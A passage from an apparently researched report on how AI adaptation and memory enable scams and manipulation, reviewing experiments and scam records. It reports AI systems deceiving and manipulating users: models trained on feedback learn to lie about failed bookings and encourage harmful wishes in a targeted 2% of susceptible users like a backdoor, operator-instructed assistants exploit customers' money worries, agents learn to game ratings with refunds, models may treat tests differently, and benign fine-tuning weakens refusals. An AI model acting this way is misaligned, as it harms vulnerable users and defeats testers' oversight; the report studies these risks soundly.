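The agent adapted to each participant through a simple form of user memory. Every day, the software gave it summaries of the previous days' conversations and the last 20 messages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with frozen weights, wrote its replies. Nobody talked to the same agent without its memory, so the experiment does not measure adaptation uplift. The agent evidently gained participants' trust despite its imperfect memory. It sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself again, and participants readily accepted its excuse of being forgetful.

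Attention may have mattered more. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one called it "a very good listener". In the five-day DeepMind trial, which did include a group without memory, people in every group felt closer to the assistant each day. A week of patient, friendly replies could produce much of the trust that Gressel and colleagues measured, even if the agent remembered little about the person.

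The comparison with human scammers is also weaker than the headline suggests. Greenberg describes the human as an expert in romance scams, but according to the paper, the human partners came from the first author's university and had six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues expect real scammers to do better. The requests also differed, since the humans recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app. Participants had agreed to keep talking for a week, whereas many real targets ignore the first message.

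The experiment is good evidence that even an AI agent using a model from early 2025 could maintain a false friendship for a week. According to Greenberg, only one participant worked out unaided that they had been talking to an AI. However, installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings, and real scams of this kind can last months.

### What records of real scams document

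Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups force trafficked workers to run online scams. In one division of about 300 people, 87% contacted targets and built trust. Senior staff took over when it was time to get the money.

All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT daily. The workers used it to polish their messages, to translate, and to draft replies from a victim's chat history. Only the last of these uses shows scammers adapting AI to individual victims, and a worker can paste the history in again the next day.

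People in these compounds already tailored their scams without AI. One survivor described having to find out a target's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then dropped people who had little money or kept expressing doubts, because building trust takes a lot of time.

AI companies have reported similar uses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that advertised to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted them, then human workers using ChatGPT and automated software continued the conversation. The scammers tailored the advertisements to a group, but they also tailored the scam to individuals to some extent, by having ChatGPT produce daily reports estimating how much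 to take from each victim in a final payment.

Another operation in the same report posed as law firms that could recover money people had lost to fraud. The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages. The FBI warned that the scam targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly, and exploited their wish to recover their losses quickly. The timing was an important part of the deception, but the scammers could get it right by knowing that someone had been defrauded, without a detailed personal profile.

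OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network in Cambodia that combined romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. The network used ChatGPT to create false identities, translate conversations and forge documents, and may have contacted hundreds of people. In both reports, OpenAI relied largely on what the scammers typed and could not verify the losses they mentioned. Like any company, it could also see only the part of a scam that passed through its own product.

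Francia and colleagues cite FBI data in which phishing and spoofing make up a large share of complaints. Business email compromise, where a fraudster might pose as an executive or supplier, has the highest median losses. These figures give some idea of the scale of fraud, but they do not show whether AI wrote a message or what the sender knew about the victim. Security reports also count different things, so Francia and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable way to tell whether phishing is becoming more targeted.

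There is strong evidence that scammers use AI, and some evidence that they use it to adapt to individual victims by putting chat histories in the prompt. None of these records describes a scammer using test-time training or a separate adapter for each victim. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that criminals were mostly adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new methods around it.

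### Generic scams and the problem of moving money

A sceptic could accept these findings and still doubt that adaptation makes much difference. Zeller (2026), in *How to Outsmart an AI*, points out that mass phishing, robocalls and template-based scams reached huge numbers of people before generative AI. In the table above, a generic email already earns 18.7 cents. The fraudster also has to receive the money and move it before a bank or the police can stop it. If a gang has enough bank accounts for only 50 payments a month, finding another 500 victims doesn't help.

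Tailoring is cheap enough to be profitable even when generic scams work. In the table, it adds 11.5 cents of profit per email, an increase of about 60%. Its advantage may also grow as people learn to recognise common templates. In Czybik and colleagues' study, a generic password email got fewer clicks than similar ones had in 2024, although staff holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the drop.

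Cost is a bigger obstacle when a scam needs a long conversation. A fraudster can send a million emails and deal only with the people who reply, but *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) points out that a fraudster using AI still has to pay for the text the model processes in every conversation. People who chat for weeks and never pay can use up the profit. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than commercial AI models. Some compounds also collect ransoms for their workers, and one of the researchers told Greenberg that the operators may therefore not yet feel forced to automate.

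That could change as models get cheaper or the police close more compounds. An AI agent does not need a building full of workers, and it could keep talking to doubtful targets whom a human team would drop. Better information about each person would still help the fraudster decide which conversations were worth paying for.

The need to move the money constrains scammers, but this step also depends partly on persuading the victim. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes authorised push payment scams, in which the victim makes the transfer. The payment comes from the right person on their usual device, so the bank doesn't see the usual signs of a stolen account. Account monitoring and payment checks can still stop some transfers.

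The fraudster also needs somewhere to send the money, often a mule account, which receives stolen funds and passes them on. Scammers tend to reveal account details only late in a conversation, which suggests that the accounts are worth protecting. Tailoring messages doesn't create more accounts, but when the number of payments is limited, a gang can still earn more by choosing richer victims and working out how much each can pay. The screening questions in the scam compounds and the estimates in the fake dating agency's daily reports both serve this purpose.

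The limit is probably tighter for smaller groups. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years, so the largest syndicates can evidently move a great deal of money. A small group with a few bank accounts may gain much less from reaching thousands of extra people. It could still take the borrower's deposit, since that requires only one account that stays open until the money arrives.

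## Manipulation learned from feedback and memory

An assistant trained to maximise approval, sales or time spent talking can learn to exploit people without anybody planning it. Memory can cause related problems without any training.

### How a reward can single people out

Training on feedback repeats four steps. The assistant replies to a user. The user reacts, perhaps by giving a thumbs-up, buying something or staying for another hour. Software converts the reaction into a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that replies with high rewards become more likely in similar conversations.

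The model can learn to treat people differently because the effect of an update depends on what else is in the prompt. If empty reassurance earns approval mainly from people who mention having nobody to talk to, the update makes empty reassurance more likely mainly after such a remark. The remark becomes a cue without anyone having to label these users as lonely or instruct the model to look for them.

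Suppose that 2% of an assistant's users depend on it heavily. They approve of sound advice 40% of the time and of empty reassurance 90% of the time. For everyone else, the figures are 80% and 50%. Average approval is then:

- sound advice for everybody: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 79.2%
- reassurance for everybody: 0.98 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 50.8%
- reassurance for the 2%, sound advice for the rest: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 80.2%

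The third policy has the highest average approval, by one percentage point. A company watching that average would see a slight improvement, although every dependent user now gets worse advice. Once the model can recognise these users, the other 98% of ratings have little influence on how it treats them, so being a small group doesn't protect them. If an assistant has user memory, the cue may be in the prompt from the start, in a stored note like the one ChatGPT saved about a lonely user.

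### The 2024 experiments with susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would act on such an incentive. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they updated the model with an algorithm that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The conversations covered four settings.

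| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip with a tool that failed | Not hearing about the failure, which they could not see | To claim success or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The rest of the conversation, if they had tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
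| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with any view, however extreme |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. But in these runs every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth than encouragement to start drinking again.

Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and others, who did not. The users' background descriptions implied that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while still giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not indicate that the gameable users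 were gullible.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Here, the trigger was the sort of person the user seemed to be. The model's weights were the same for every user, so the adaptation to each one came entirely from the prompt. The researchers expect that giving each user a separate adapter would make the problem worse, but they did not test this.

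They tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so a developer relying on them would have thought the remedy had worked.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and training the model against the vetoed replies instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. In the therapy and political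 settings, the model could still learn plainly harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

Standard tests also missed much of the change. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed about the same after training, and with 2% gameable users they did not differ from the original model's. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so checking the reasoning for open malice would have missed most cases.

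These are early results from small models. The same harms emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion weights, but all the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that the 2% result matters as long as a few real people reward harmful replies. That is plausible, but their susceptible users were probably easier to recognise than real ones, because another model wrote their descriptions to hint at the weakness. Real ratings are also noisier, and a lonely person may mention being lonely only once in a month of unrelated questions.

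### What later work has confirmed

Later research supports the general result that training a model to win people over can make it less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two other small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social-media users. Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Some of the large percentage increases were small in absolute terms. For example, disinformation in Qwen's social-media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell.

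El and Zou also tested one of their models with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. What the model learned from simulated customers carried over to people to some extent. But deception probably explains little of this preference, since the share of descriptions that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

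Williams and colleagues also cite a concurrent study in which training on human annotators' feedback led models to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions. A model usually has no information about individual annotators, so it can learn tricks that work on most of them but not tricks for a particular one. El and Zou's study also had no susceptible minority. The selective targeting of 2% of users therefore still needs to be replicated with a current model and real people.

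### When the operator wants it

Suppose the company with the dependent users finds out why its approval ratings rose. If it keeps training on those ratings anyway, it is making a business decision to continue what began as an accident.

An operator can also skip the training and write its goal into the instructions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models in 540 everyday situations. In one, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no goal in its instructions, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

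For each situation, the researchers recorded which option a model recommended by itself and then made the other option the operator's goal. They also compared each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. The targeting effect is the difference between these two groups in how much the goal raised the share of replies that used the customer's situation as pressure. If that share rose by 15 percentage points for customers short of money and by 5 for the others, the targeting effect would be 10 points.

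Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so. Among the nine open models, a plain instruction raised the share of replies pushing the goal from 13.9% to 54.1%. The average targeting effect was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money worries, rising to 11.6 and 15.8 when the instructions offered points for success and told the model to think about what the customer believed, wanted and feared.

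The models did not exploit every weakness. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, and customers who knew little about the subject faced slightly less of this pressure than those who knew more. Not every newer model behaved worse. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3% but used money worries less often than it used the opposite statement. The newest Gemini model, however, had targeting effects of about 20 points for both distress and money worries. How well a customer is protected from a manipulative operator may depend on which company trained the underlying model.

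Jiang and colleagues measured single replies to artificial customers and did not measure what people did afterwards, but they cite an experiment with human participants in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful, so an operator who deployed such advisers might get few complaints.

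It can also be hard to show that the operator is responsible. When the model was instructed to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser, two human annotators could tell whether a reply had a hidden goal in only 56% and 66% of 50 cases. Even with a record of every conversation, the borrower might be unable to show whether the lender had asked for the pressure or the model had produced it unprompted.

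### Training on a simulated listener's beliefs

A sale or a refusal comes at the end of a conversation, so it is hard to tell from the outcome which remark made the difference. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (October 2026) introduce a way to reward a persuader after every turn. The persuader is a model with 4 billion weights. It talks to a larger model playing a person with a hidden reason for resisting, such as a dislike of pressure or a belief tied to their identity.

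After each exchange, software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds three yes-or-no questions for the listener. They ask whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is convincing, and whether it is becoming more open to the proposal. The software reads the probabilities that the listener model gives to "yes" and "no", then deletes the copy, so the questions don't affect the real conversation. The listener's belief score and the persuader's reward are

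Bₜ = average over the three questions of [p(yes) − p(no)]

rewardₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

If the listener's score rises from −0.2 to 0.4 after a remark, the persuader receives a reward of 0.3. If the score was already 0.4 and stays there, the reward is zero. A separate reward for the final decision ranges from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, adjusted according to another model's rating of the persuader's strategy.

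The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios. The same model trained without the belief scores reached 35.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models without this training, reached 25.8%. But when Liu and colleagues doubled the weight of the belief scores, acceptance fell to 30.0%, because the persuader made listeners more receptive without getting them to commit.

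The trained persuader typically opened with questions about the listener's concerns, then proposed a specific plan and requested a decision. It had learned to identify the listener's kind of resistance before choosing an approach. It needs the belief scores only during training and afterwards works from the conversation alone, so an operator could use it on people whose thoughts software cannot read.

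The persuader's success against simulated listeners may not carry over to people. The listeners follow written rules, including one that makes them permanently resistant to any strategy the persuader repeats more than twice without progress. A persuader can learn to exploit such rules, but people are less consistent. Even among simulated listeners, success varied widely, with the same persuader convincing 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 75% of those played by GPT-5.6 Luna. Simulated listeners also have no savings to lose and cannot call a relative for a second opinion. Liu and colleagues treat transfer to people as an open question.

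### How memory changes answers without training

Stored notes can also change how a model treats a returning user, even though its weights stay the same. Four benchmarks examine this. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIST, in which a user expresses a misconception in one conversation and the model answers a related question later. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PASB, which tests personal agents that decide what to write down. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives models ready-made memories, and *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants overuse stored memories.

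| Benchmark | What it varies | Models | Main result | Step most responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | The full earlier conversation or notes from one of three memory systems | 5 | On moral questions, GPT-5.2 adopted the user's mistake 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 18.1% to 41.2% with notes | Writing the notes |
| PASB | How and when the user makes a claim, and which of two agent programs runs the model | 16 | Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs that saved it and 35.6% of runs that did not | Writing the notes |
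| PersistBench | Whether the memories are irrelevant, biasing or useful | 18 | Median failure rates of 53% for irrelevant memories and 97% for sycophancy | Using the notes |
| OP-Bench | Four memory methods, compared with no memory | 6 | Scores 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory | Selecting and using the notes |

The clearest evidence concerns how memory systems write notes. In MIST, the conversations usually included the assistant's side, but the memory systems mostly extracted what the user had said. With one of them, Mem0, sycophancy was almost as common when the assistant had criticised the misconception (42.1%) as when it had supported it (43.7%), but fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with summaries of both sides that were about as compressed, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. The loss of context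 in the notes therefore seems to matter more than their brevity.

Sycophancy also depended on how the prompt presented the conversation. When the prompt included the whole conversation, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was 12.6% under a minimal instruction and 21.4% when the conversation was presented as memories. The subject of the questions had a larger effect. GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate never exceeded 3.7% on the science and medical questions, so a model may hold its position better when it can already answer the question correctly.

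Agents can also make a claim sound more certain when they save it. In one PASB task, a user says that throwing things away is never right and prefers a method called Sentimental Archiving, and the agent saves this preference. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item. In 38.8% of runs, the agent's note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, and in 25.0% it left out that the claim came from the user. An agent might similarly turn the borrower's "I suppose I'll have to take out a loan" into "Plans to take out a loan".

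The gap between 68.1% and 35.6% does not by itself prove that saving a claim causes later failures, because an agent that readily agrees may be more likely both to save the claim and to repeat it. But when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the gap was still 28.4 points. When they strongly instructed one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save such claims, its failures fell from about 36% to 30%, roughly its rate in runs without a saved claim.

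Newer models failed less often in this test. With one of the agent programs, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. But across the newest models from four companies, failures were still 2.4 times as common when the agent had saved the claim.

OP-Bench suggests that poor selection of notes adds to the problem. Memory systems often retrieved irrelevant notes, and the models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention per token as the question. Attention shows which text the model draws on, but not that the notes caused the bad answer. Half of OP-Bench measures repetition, so its overall score is a poor guide to sycophancy. On a more relevant part of the benchmark, which tests whether a model resists a user's factual errors, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 out of 100 without memory and between 37.8 and 44.4 with it.

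PersistBench shows that better note-taking would not be enough, because its models misused notes that someone else had written. Its figures are much higher than one should expect in everyday use, however. The researchers searched for examples likely to cause failures, and counted a model as failing if any one of three answers was bad. A model that gave a bad answer 60% of the time, independently on each attempt, would fail

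1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%

of such items. Pulipaka and colleagues' control is more informative than the headline figure. Sycophancy fell substantially when they removed the memories, so the difficulty of the questions was not the only cause.

### From agreement to manipulation

Agreeing with the user is often harmless or useful, so these benchmarks do not by themselves show that an assistant with a memory is already manipulating its users. When the user in MIST had the right answer, notes from Mem0 led models to correct 86.7% of their initial mistakes on moral questions. An assistant also agrees with the borrower when it remembers that he decided not to take out a loan and stops suggesting one.

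Steering also differs from sycophancy in that the assistant changes the user's views instead of following them. A sycophantic assistant would support the loan if the borrower leaned towards it and oppose it if he leaned away, but a lender needs an assistant that moves him towards the loan in both cases. The memory benchmarks measure only how far a user's views change a model's answers, so they do not measure how far the model can change those views.

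In Liu and colleagues' experiment with simulated listeners, the persuader, before training, made listeners feel that it understood their concerns but did not make them more open to its proposal. Real people may respond differently, and an assistant that flatters someone for months might earn trust that it could use later. In Google DeepMind's five-day trial, however, memory did not make people feel closer to the assistant.

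In experiments on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India, Akbulut and colleagues measured models' tendency to use manipulative tactics separately from how well those tactics worked. According to Jiang and colleagues' account of the results, which came from 10,101 participants, a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict its success. A low sycophancy score does not guarantee safety either, because the models that Williams and colleagues trained to exploit people often scored about the same as before the training.

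An assistant can still manipulate a user by agreeing with him if he already leans the way the operator wants. If the borrower is half persuaded to take out the loan because he feels guilty, the lender's assistant only has to agree with him and leave out his brother's offer.

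## Testing an adaptive system before release

Someone testing the lender's assistant before release would probably start it with an empty memory. Without notes about the borrower's guilt or his brother's offer, the assistant could not exploit the guilt or leave out the offer. The test report could be accurate and still miss the danger, because the assistant collects this information only after release.

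### When a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that a test result is no longer valid once a model's weights change in use. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so new learning can overwrite it. Even without users pushing back against refusals, CodeBot, the essay's imaginary coding assistant, might learn ways of exploiting software flaws from security researchers who have good reason to discuss them, which would make the original test of its abilities out of date. It might also learn to recognise formal, systematic questions as tests and answer them more cautiously than it answers ordinary users.

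Testing CodeBot continuously would not fully solve the problem, because it could learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Testers can prevent this by testing a copy and then deleting the copy. But that doesn't help if CodeBot has already learned what a test looks like from users who probe it in the same way.

Most deployed assistants do not learn this way, however, because their weights stay frozen after release, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes. *Continual Learning in Token Space* mentions one exception, the code editor Cursor, which keeps training its code-completion feature while people use it, though the updates are not specific to each user. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative accepts that the leading models do not yet learn at large scale while in use. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* expects learning through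 stored memories to spread first, because it is cheap and people can inspect and reverse it. Before letting a deployed model change its own weights, teams would need good answers on matters such as privacy, forgetting and undoing bad updates.

For an assistant with frozen weights, this objection defeats the argument as the Initiative states it. How far stored notes can change such an assistant's behaviour is a separate question.

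### How harmless adaptation weakens refusals

Most of the evidence on changing weights comes from fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that training models on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers can make them less safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers on a safety benchmark rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on one such dataset, Alpaca, and from 4.5% to 23.9% after training on another, Dolly. Fraud and deception were among the categories where safety fell most consistently, along with malware, economic harm and political campaigning.

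These were models from 2023, but newer ones have the same weakness. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. In one version of Ministral-8B, it rose from 24.3% to 91.7%.

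The type of data made a large difference. Training on Alpaca with LoRA, the adapter method, weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the seven main models. Training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly did not, although the mathematics problems weakened refusals in one model by 23 to 35 points. Cao and colleagues also repeated each run with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the arbitrary choices in training. Versions that differed only in their seed varied in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points, and by as much as 26.

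Per-user adapters often use LoRA too, so they could have the same side effect. But Cao and colleagues trained on 1,600 examples from general datasets, and one person's messages might affect a model differently. A user who asks for help with everything from recipes to tax might provide data that resembles Alpaca, while someone who uses an assistant only for mathematics homework might leave its refusals intact. An operator would need to test the adapters to find out. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that people can also use test-time training to weaken refusals on purpose.

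Memory can weaken a model's refusals even when its weights stay frozen. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, as they learned from experience. One coding agent worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote notes on the strategies that had worked. With these notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4% with an empty memory, and successfully carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%. The longer prompt may explain some of the change, whatever the notes contained. But the notes came from ordinary programming, and nobody had tried to make the agent less safe.

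Shao and colleagues also gave leading models invented records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Without the records, the models gave no unsafe responses to the test requests. With them, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good feedback in more than 60% of cases, at the expense of the user or the company. In one case, a user had been shot, and the medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the records to expose the problem, so the 60% figure doesn't indicate how often it would arise in ordinary use.

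An adaptive system can become unsafe gradually or suddenly. Models that trained themselves on coding tasks became steadily less safe over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent with a memory stayed stable for 50 rounds, then abruptly became unsafe by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. This was a single run with ten test questions at each check, so it is weak evidence about how common sudden failures are, but it shows that one highly rated action can be enough to cause one.

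These results weaken the objection based on frozen weights. At least one published risk assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), already accounts for this by comparing agents' unsafe responses with and without accumulated memories of successful tasks.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Testers can measure how often a model refuses requests from its answers alone, but they need human participants to find out whether it can manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such a study, and the company used its methods to assess a model it released, Gemini 3 Pro. The study had 10,101 participants across nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

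Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, for example, they rated their support for police use of live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one safer and one riskier, and in health they chose between two fictional food supplements.

About a third of the participants, the control group, then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, without knowing that it had been instructed to argue for one side. One version of the instructions gave the model only this hidden goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. The other version told it to use specific manipulative tactics.

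Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to take a step such as signing a petition or consulting an adviser. They also made a decision involving money: donating part of their bonus to a campaign group, investing a bonus in their chosen funds, or giving up part of it for a trial of the supplement. The table gives the results for money and for changing sides, calculated from the study's counts. The figures for changing sides include only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

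| Subject and outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance, where it changed both opinions and decisions about money. In policy, it changed opinions, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. In health, the model changed more minds than the cards only when it was instructed to manipulate participants. They found it repetitive on this subject, and the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. As in the studies of tailored messages, the measured effect depends on how persuasive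 the alternative is.

The researchers also looked for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. These rates are approximate because another model identified the cues, with 95% accuracy on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones.

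Manipulative cues were more than three times as common with the explicit instructions, but none of the policy outcomes differed significantly between the two AI groups. This is the main reason propensity, how often a model tries to manipulate people, did not reliably predict its efficacy. Some tactics may even backfire. People changed their minds less often when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more often when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations do not establish cause and effect, since a model might appeal to guilt mainly with people who are already resisting. Most of the persuasion in both groups may also have come from ordinary arguments.

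A developer therefore can't count manipulative cues instead of measuring what happens to people. Failed attempts at manipulation still matter, though, because they are a process harm.

Results from one country may not apply to another. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act on their final view in the health and policy experiments, for example, even though fewer of them had strengthened their original opinion.

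The study did not vary the information the model had about each person, so it cannot measure adaptation uplift. It also had no group of people who talked to the same model without a hidden goal, so the comparison with the cards cannot separate the effect of the goal from the effect of having a conversation.

### An experiment to measure adaptation uplift

DeepMind's five-day trial with a personal assistant had the opposite limitation. It compared an assistant with and without memory, but the assistant had no hidden aim. An experiment that combined the two studies could test the same model in four states:

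- with no personal information
- with a profile in its prompt, based on a questionnaire
- with user memory from several earlier sessions
- with an adapter that the system updates after each session

Half the participants in each state would talk to an assistant with neutral instructions to help them decide. The other half would talk to one with harmful instructions, which give it a hidden goal of steering them towards the worse option. The researchers would assign people at random to the resulting eight groups.

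One option in the decision must be objectively and identifiably worse. For example, participants could choose between two bonus plans, one of which pays less after fees. Earlier sessions should also include small decisions, so that the assistant can learn which appeals each participant responds to, as well as facts about them.

Suppose these are the shares of people who choose the worse plan:

| State of the assistant | Neutral instructions | Harmful instructions |
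|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 10% | 20% |
| Memory over several sessions | 12% | 25% |

With harmful instructions, the adaptation uplift is 25 − 20 = 5 percentage points. With neutral instructions, memory also raises the share by 2 points, perhaps because people trust a familiar assistant and pay less attention to the fees. The part of the uplift specific to the harmful goal is therefore

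(25 − 20) − (12 − 10) = 3 percentage points

The neutral groups would also show whether memory has benefits. If memory reduced bad choices from 10% to 7% when the assistant was honest, a regulator would want to weigh that reduction against the harm.

Unintended differences between the groups could distort the result. Everyone should attend the same number of sessions, so that growing familiarity affects all groups equally. The assistant with no personal information should have the same instructions to personalise its answers, the same time to reason, and the best general sales pitch the researchers can find.

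The adapter needs a further control because updating weights might make the model more willing to follow harmful instructions, even if it has learned nothing useful about the person. Researchers could check for this with the wrong-person control that Xie and colleagues used, giving some participants an adapter trained on someone else's conversations.

### How many people the experiment needs

Too small an experiment could easily miss a real uplift. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

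n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing the worse plan without and with adaptation. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that if adaptation makes no difference, the experiment will wrongly find one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size. For a rise from 20% to 25%,

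n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

For a rise from 20% to 22%,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716) / 0.0004 ≈ 6,500

The eight groups would need about 8,700 people in total to detect the larger difference and 52,000 to detect the smaller one. The first figure is below the total for DeepMind's manipulation study. The second is below the 76,977 in the largest political persuasion experiment, but its participants did not have to return for several sessions. If a quarter of participants dropped out, the researchers would need to recruit about 1,450 per group instead of 1,090 to detect the larger difference. They would also need to check whether people who found the assistant pushy were more likely to leave.

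Isolating the harmful part of the uplift requires even more people because it involves comparing four groups instead of two, and the random error in each group adds to the uncertainty. Detecting the 3-point difference in the example would take about 4,700 people per group.

A trial with 330 people per group, roughly the size of DeepMind's five-day trial, could reliably detect an increase in bad choices from 20% only if the rate reached about 29%. Finding no significant difference in such a trial would not justify calling a system safe. The trial could miss a 2-point increase, which would mean 20,000 more bad choices among a million borrowers. How large an increase is acceptable depends on the risk thresholds that laws and company frameworks set.

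### Measuring beliefs after every message

A test that measures opinions only before and after a conversation can miss part of the effect of adaptation. Suppose an assistant with a memory opens with the argument that suits a borrower, while one without a memory needs five exchanges to find it. Both might persuade him by the end, so the test would show no uplift, even though the first assistant could have persuaded him with a single text message.

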